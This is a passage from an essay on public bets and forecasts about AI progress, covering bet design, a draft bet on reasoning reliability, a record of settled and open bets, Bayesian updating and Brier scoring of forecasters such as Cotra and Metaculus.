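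Unequal wealth is harder to fix, since raising the stake until a rich bettor cares could ruin a poor one. It is probably better to keep the stakes small and have both sides publish their probabilities. Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) did this in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning and his opponent gave him 4%, which readers could not have worked out from the stakes alone.

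The event being bet on can also make the payment worth less. If the people betting on explosive growth expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them afterward, their break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. Someone who bets on human extinction gets nothing even if they win.

In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan, the optimist, paid first, so Yudkowsky can enjoy the money even if he is right. Caplan gave him $100, and Yudkowsky will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. The terms also cover replacement of the inflation index and pass the debt to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

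The stakes look like even odds, but Caplan could have invested his $100. With a real interest rate *r* and *T* years to wait, the probability of doom at which both men break even is

$$1 - \frac{(1+r)^T}{2}$$

Caplan should accept if he thinks the probability is lower, and Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks it is higher. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn in 2026. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That is less than four years away, but the table treats it as four.

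| Real interest rate | Implied chance of doom, 13 years | Implied chance of doom, 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | About 0% | 38% |

The same wording therefore gave Caplan a much better deal in 2026, as he points out. He described the first bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from a loan. Financially it doesn't differ much, but the bet also publicly records what two well-known people expected. That record may not show what Yudkowsky really believed, because he explained that he had partly been joking about exploiting Caplan's winning streak and that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief.

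An optimist who prepays may not be paid back after winning. Another commenter noted that Yudkowsky's ability to pay might depend on how seriously he takes his own forecast, since somebody who expects the world to end has little reason to save. If Caplan thinks there is a 10% chance that he won't be paid, he breaks even at a 28% chance of doom instead of 35%, at 2% interest. Colbourn also made a €10,000 bet of this kind. Under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one person suggested that he could have looked for better terms, but doubted he would have found them, because these bets have no market.

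Ann and Ben don't need any of this for a test of short questions a year from now. Carla can hold the money.

### A draft bet

The draft below tests whether reasoning failures have become rare on questions nobody has asked before. It doesn't test whether scaling was the cause, because Ann can choose any model, however its makers trained it. The pass mark is 95% because a lower one, such as 85%, would pass a model that still fails 15% of simple questions. With 200 questions, a model with 97.5% accuracy would have about a 99% chance of passing, compared with about 7% at 92% accuracy and less than 1% at 90%.

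Ann and Ben should first test a current model on 40 similar questions and then throw those questions away. If the model gets nearly everything right, they may find that they both expect Ann to win. They could then change the odds, ask harder questions, or admit that they no longer disagree about this.

To set the stakes, Ann and Ben each write down the probability that the model will pass, and they use the midpoint. Ann wrote 80% and Ben 40%, so the midpoint is 60% and Ann stakes $600 against Ben's $400. Going by their own probabilities, each expects to gain $200. However, Ann could have gotten better terms by understating her probability. If she had written 70%, the midpoint would have fallen to 55%, and she would have staked only $550 against Ben's $450.

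The test costs more than the bet is worth. Paying volunteers $20 an hour, at a minute per question, would cost almost $900, and running the model could cost another $400. That may be why bettors often settle for someone else's benchmark. A magazine or a forecasting group could reasonably pay for one good test and let many people bet on it.

1. Claim: A publicly available language model can answer short, original reasoning questions about as reliably as an attentive adult. Ann bets that it can, and Ben bets that it can't.
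2. Model: On 1 December 2027, before seeing any questions, Ann names one model that anyone in the United States can use that day for a fee. Carla records its exact version and uses its highest standard reasoning setting.
3. Tools and budget: The model gets no internet access, code execution, outside files or memory of earlier questions. It may write out its reasoning and spend up to $2 and 30 minutes on each question. An unfinished answer counts as wrong.
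4. Questions: Ann and Ben each appoint a writer. By 1 November 2027, each writer gives Carla 160 questions in English and a sealed answer key. Every question has at most 100 words and a short answer, and concerns objects, places, quantities, times or everyday causes. No more than two questions from a writer may share a structure. The writers copy no published puzzles and show no question to a language model.
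5. Screening: Five adults with no connection to Ann or Ben answer every question. Carla removes any question that one of them gets wrong, then randomly picks 100 from each writer's remaining questions. A writer who has fewer than 100 left must write more, and the same rules apply to those.
6. Human baseline: Twenty other adults answer 50 questions each, without help. If they get less than 95% right overall, the writers produce a new set and Carla postpones the test by two months. If this happens again, the bet is void.
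7. Test: Carla asks the model each question once, in a new conversation, with an instruction to put its final answer on the last line. She repeats a question only if a technical fault prevents any answer from appearing.
8. Marking: Two people mark the final answers from the model and the adults in one mixed list, without knowing who gave which. They follow the answer key and accept any wording with the same meaning. If they disagree, Carla decides before she looks up where the answer came from.
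9. Result: Ann wins if the model gets at least 190 of the 200 questions right. Otherwise Ben wins.
10. Judge: Carla settles disputes within 14 days, and David replaces her if she can't serve. The judge may interpret these terms but can't change the pass mark or remove a question after the test begins.
11. Void: The bet is also void if no model meets term 2 or neither judge can serve. Carla then returns the stakes. If Ann or Ben leaks a question before the test, that person loses.
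12. Early settlement: Either person may concede in writing at any time and pay in full. Nobody can claim victory before the test.
13. Payment: Ann gives Carla $600 and Ben gives her $400 when they sign. Carla keeps the money in an account that pays interest, credits each of them with their own share, and pays the winner within 14 days of the result. They split the cost of the test equally. If either dies first, Carla returns the stakes but still runs the test.
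14. Record: Ann and Ben publish these terms and their own probabilities when they sign. Carla publishes every question, answer and mark within a month of the result.

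## What have the bets taught forecasters?

Ann and Ben would publish their probabilities along with their terms. Most real bettors published only the terms, so a list of winners doesn't show who forecasts well. People who gave probabilities for many questions and then scored their own forecasts provide more useful evidence.

### The record up to October 2026

| Claim | Made | Odds or stake | Outcome | Settled |
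| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will end the world by 2030 (Yudkowsky, later Colbourn, against Caplan) | 2017 and 2026 | Caplan prepays and gets double back | Open | Due January 2030 |
| At most one of seven AI milestones will occur (Barnett and Besiroglu) | April 2022 | Even for 2026, 3 to 1 for 2030 | Both men conceded | Early, in 2023 |
| An AI will win International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gold by the end of 2025 | 2021–22 | Yudkowsky 16%, Christiano 8%, no money | Gold in July 2025 | On time |
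| No AGI by 2029 (Marcus and others, to Musk) | 2022 | $500,000 | No reply | Never agreed |
| Two critics will find lots of failures in GPT-4 in a day (Marcus, to Alexander) | June 2022 | None named | Alexander refused | Never agreed |
| The first AGI will need no neurosymbolic shift, or no shift at all (Alexander against Marcus) | June 2022 | Alexander 66% and 40% | Open | No date, stake or judge |
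| An image generator will draw three of five odd scenes (Alexander against Vitor) | June 2022 | Even, $100 | Alexander won | On time, after an early claim that he withdrew |
| An AI will get A's on five of six exams (Barnett against Caplan) | January 2023 | Cash bet | Open | Due January 2029 |
| GPTs will never solve the A::B puzzle (Taelin) | April 2024 | $10,000 prize | Entrants won | Within two days |
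| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk, with an offer against it from Marcus and Hankejh) | 2024 | $10 million | No reply, and the claim failed | Never agreed |
| Taelin's company will have AGI by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Up to $100,000 | The claim failed | No known taker |
| AI will manage eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 (Brundage against Marcus) | December 2024 | 10 to 1 | Open | Due after 2027 |
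| Deep learning will beat program synthesis (Besiroglu against Knoop) | By early 2025 | Unclear | No winner announced | Unclear |
| Image failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 (Marcus, to Alexander) | July 2025 | None named | No known agreement | Never agreed |
| The US economy will stay basically normal until 2029 (deBoer, to Alexander) | February 2026 | $5,000 | Alexander preferred 2036 | Never agreed |
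| US output per person will grow 15% in a year by 2033 (MacAskill's side against Moll's) | August 2026 | $60,000 against $240,000 | Open | Due after 2033 |

People who bet that models would keep failing a specific test have mostly lost. Vitor lost on the pictures, Taelin on the puzzle, and Barnett and Besiroglu on the milestones. The Olympiad medal surprised Christiano more than it surprised Yudkowsky, and Kelvin appears to have won $500 from Michael Vassar on it. Marcus would very likely have won his bet on GPT-4, but that bet required only that some failures exist.

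Predictions that human-level AI was about to arrive have done no better. Musk's and Taelin's predictions for 2025 were both wrong, and Musk ignored both offers to bet. Brundage's deadline is still more than a year away.

The settled bets against specific abilities depend on only four outcomes (the pictures, the puzzle, the milestones and the medal), which is too few to support a rate such as "sceptics lose nine times out of ten". If the sceptics had had an even chance each time, they would still have lost all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The four also overlap, since the medal was one of the milestones.

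Refusals bias the record further, because a list of settled bets leaves out those that one side could see it would lose. Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet because he expected to lose, and Musk never took up an offer that Marcus would have won. Both bets would have counted as wins for sceptics if accepted.

A collection of predictions can easily show the opposite pattern. *2025 in AI predictions* grades twelve forecasts about 2025, and nine of them overestimated AI. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score that year was 37.2%. It notes a selection effect in its sample, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect AI to be impressive.

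### Wrong about the model or wrong about the judge?

Alexander's picture bet also attracted outside forecasters, who predicted a slightly different event. Alexander and Vitor had chosen Gwern to settle disputes, but Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The community forecast from 85 people was 90%, with a range of 86% to 91%. On Manifold, 187 people traded on the same question, and the last price was 62%. Both questions resolved to No in January 2024, when Chen passed only two of DALL-E 3's five pictures.

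A forecast like this combines two probabilities. If *c* is the chance that some model can draw the scenes, and *j* is the chance that the judge agrees when it has, then

$$P(\text{Yes}) = c \times j$$

A trader who was 90% sure of the technology and 70% sure of Chen would have said 63%, almost exactly the Manifold price. So would a trader who trusted Chen completely and gave the technology 63%. (These calculations ignore the chance that the judge passes a model that has failed.) We can't tell from the No which kind of mistake most traders made.

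"Always know your judge," Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *2023 prediction evaluations*. He bet on No when the price was 71% because Chen, the judge, seemed to be asking whether people could work out the prompt from the picture, which is a much harder standard than whether the picture matches the prompt. He made money, but he also guessed that the latest version of Midjourney would succeed, and Chen rejected all 50 of the Midjourney images he collected.

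Chen's strictness can't explain the whole result. Any judge would have failed DALL-E 3's llamas, which had no bell near the tail, and its ravens, which had no key. A lenient judge might have accepted the fox and given Alexander his third pass, but anyone who was 90% confident had misjudged both the model and Chen. Chen himself forecast well, saying in the same post that he was still confident Alexander would win by 2025.

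People continued to worry about the strict grading. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four passes but expressed concern that Chen would find the basketball not red enough. Chen was not the relevant judge, and Gwern later accepted the ball's colour.

Another market left much less to the judge's discretion. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) would resolve to Yes if Midjourney spelled "Pizza" correctly on a neon sign in at least 10 of 20 images of a concrete building. Midjourney had managed 1 of 20 in March, and the market resolved to No in December. One trader called the price history a good example of a bias towards AI on the site.

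Anyone who lost money on Yes had overestimated Midjourney, because the terms favoured Yes. The market's creator could test up to once a day and stop at the first success. A model that spelled the word correctly 30% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of reaching 10 out of 20 in a single test, but about a 77% chance of doing so at least once in 30 daily tests.

### How far should one result move a belief?

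Suppose one theory of language models gives a new model a 90% chance of passing some test, and a rival theory gives it 60%. You begin with no preference between them, and the model passes. The probability that the first theory is right becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 60\%$$

A pass raises the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 60%, though one side will probably celebrate it. A pass was likely under both theories, so it can't separate them well. A failure would have been stronger evidence, because its probability was 10% under the first theory and 40% under the second, and it would have lowered the first theory's probability to 20%.

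Several tests do much better. In odds, each pass multiplies the case for the first theory by 1.5 (0.9 divided by 0.6) and each failure multiplies it by 0.25. If the model passes nine tests out of ten, the odds become

$$1.5^9 \times 0.25 \approx 9.6$$

to 1, or about 91%. If it passes only six, they fall to about 0.04 to 1, and the first theory has a probability of about 4%. The tests have to be independent, though. Ten counting puzzles that one model passes because of one improvement in its training are closer to a single test.

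A bet's result is evidence about the theories behind it only if the probabilities came from those theories, and people's forecasts are often just quick guesses. A reader made that objection when Christiano suggested that a gold medal should double an onlooker's odds of trusting Yudkowsky over him. If the onlooker started at 50%, doubling the odds would raise trust in Yudkowsky to 67%, while the reader's preferred factor of about 1.05 would raise it to only 51%.

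Christiano would have preferred "a bigger portfolio of bets", but he and Yudkowsky had trouble finding disagreements that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky had named several events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have collected his winnings until the world was close to ending. He remarked that worldviews are usually modestly undermined and seldom falsified.

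### Scoring probabilities

In 2023, Jessica Taylor, who blogs about AI, made a forecast close to the original dispute about reasoning failures. It concerned a prompt for a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. People can do this by writing two doubles and two triples, then adding ten other words. She thought models might solve that exact prompt by 2025, but that "probably something nearby that's easy for humans" would still be too hard for them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, she graded the forecast false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

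It was honest of her to grade it, but "probably" could mean 55% or 95%, so we can't tell how wrong she was. A commenter under *2023 in AI predictions* instead guessed there was a 50% chance that, by the end of 2024, the person he was answering would be unable to design, within an hour, a task that defeated the best public AI agent but that at least 5% of college graduates could do in five minutes.

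The Brier rule turns numbers like his into scores. If you give an event the probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, your score over *n* forecasts is

$$B = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and the commenter's 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
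| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus: an image model wins the bet in 2023 | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| Manifold: the same | 62% | No | 0.38 |
| Christiano: IMO gold by 2025 | 8% | Yes | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky: the same | 16% | Yes | 0.71 |
| Aidan McLau: an OpenAI model solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Alexander: Marcus admits that a newer model is significantly better | 97% | Yes | 0.001 |

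The rule rewards honesty. If you believe the chance is *q* but report *p*, the score you should expect is

$$(p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 70% and says 95% to sound bold expects 0.27 instead of 0.21. A wager gives much less information. Alexander accepted even odds against Vitor, which tells us only that he thought his chances were at least 50%.

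The scores in the table still shouldn't decide whom to trust, because each is for one question and the questions differ in difficulty. Metaculus shows why. The picture question was one of fifty in a contest that Alexander ran for 2023, and Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that Metaculus did better over the whole set than 99.5% of entrants. Under the Brier rule, a miss at 90% adds about 0.016 to an average over fifty questions, while answering 50% would have added 0.005. Anyone who had judged Metaculus by the picture bet alone would have dismissed one of the best forecasters in the contest. (The article says the contest used Metaculus's own scoring function, while *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024), an interactive guide to the data, says it used the Brier score.)

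Luck matters a lot even in a contest of fifty questions. About 3,300 people entered the part of the contest that limited research to five minutes per question. Five of the previous year's top fifteen entered again, and on average they did better than 88% of the field, which is good but far from the top. Alexander, who later won his bet with Vitor, did about as well. Giving 50% to every question would have scored slightly better than the average entrant.

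Mowshowitz's trading record has a similar problem. He won on 30 of 42 markets, or 71%, when the opening prices implied about 58%, and he assumed he had been lucky. If the markets were independent and he had a 58% chance of winning each, he would have done at least that well about 5% of the time.

### Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions

In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones, so she expected it to do four of the first group and one of the second.

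She graded them in August, with help from two AI models. Of the 80% tasks, AI had clearly beaten a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest Olympiad problem. It could probably also make a short, low-quality visual novel. She wasn't sure it could organise a child's birthday party, and she had found no coherent four-minute film, although she expected one by December.

AI had not yet done four of the five 20% tasks, including the wedding. The fifth was to write a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a program could check, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write the paper. She still decided in Planned Obsolescence that AI had beaten this prediction in spirit.

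Her score depends heavily on such rulings.

| | The paper doesn't count | The paper counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No party or film by December | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Both by December | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A forecaster whose 80% and 20% probabilities were exactly right would expect to score 0.16, in the middle of this range. Ten forecasts are too few to show whether Cotra is well calibrated, that is, whether things she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A single decision about what counts as writing a paper changes the score by 0.06.

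The yes-or-no scores also leave out how quickly AI reached her milestones, which she found most informative. AI seemed to be reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but a task that AI first manages in July scores the same as one it first manages on 31 December. She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as the full automation of AI research, which she had put at 10%. One reason was that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

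### Panels of forecasters

Larger groups have tended to expect too little from AI, though not always. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) predicted AI progress and various catastrophes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions that have resolved. Both groups underestimated AI on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters did so by more, so their skill at forecasting elections and wars evidently didn't carry over to AI.

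The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and others. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent results that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Some of those forecasts haven't come due, so this is weaker evidence than a score on resolved forecasts. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier, which is the direction you would expect their forecasts to move.

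In a survey for 2025, however, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Cotra took part and did slightly worse on benchmarks, overestimating scores on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast.

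Her least accurate forecast was for revenue. She predicted $17 billion, and the survey's organisers reported $30.5 billion. Some of that error may come from her starting figure, the organisers' estimate of about $4.5 billion for 2024, which she multiplied by the growth she expected. A friend later put the true 2024 figure at $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given about $24 billion. Forecasters who are asked about growth should therefore check the baseline before they estimate the trend.

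These surveys don't support a simple correction such as adding ten points to every benchmark forecast. People who chose to fill in a survey about AI in late 2024 probably followed the field more closely than the superforecasters of 2022, and they had seen ChatGPT. A long series of questions can also take years to resolve. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could use only 69 of the 111 questions that Metaculus had run for the funder Open Philanthropy since 2019, because the other 42 had not yet resolved clearly.

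### Did the losers change their minds?

Barnett changed his forecasts and said by how much. When he conceded the milestones bet, he had already moved his expected dates for advanced AI years earlier and was betting against Caplan on the side of faster progress. But he didn't adopt all of his opponents' views. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, in 2025 he still expected US economic growth to stay below 15% in every year up to 2029, even though he thought a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress would look roughly right until about then.

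Besiroglu, who lost with him, has since bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each. He got 3-to-1 odds in his favour, so he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average. The bet is much more optimistic about AI than his 2022 position that AI would probably miss nearly all of the milestones, though at those odds it isn't a confident prediction.

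In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In 2025, he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He lost no money on the first guess, and no bet required him to explain the delay.

Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the picture bet had tested. Vitor conceded and complained only about how Alexander had behaved. Marcus, who hadn't bet, accepted the result but accused Alexander of a motte and bailey, proving a modest claim and then celebrating a bolder one. He added that very different mechanisms can produce the same output, so a few correct pictures are weak evidence of how a system works. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that his original post had already dealt with most of this, and that it was trivial to show 4o succeeding on new prompts of similar difficulty.

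An objection that appears only after a loss deserves suspicion, but Marcus had made his in 2022, when he told Alexander that what mattered was whether the general kind of error recurred. When a commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked whether he was surprised by how well the systems now worked compared with what he had expected in 2022, Marcus answered that publicly known examples are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train on them. He may be right, but he didn't say what he had expected, which a probability recorded in 2022 would have shown.

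Christiano had written down in advance how much a gold medal would change his forecast for transformative AI, so people can now ask him whether it did. When he confirmed the result in 2025, one reader of the original post said they had lost track of which views had produced the disagreement.
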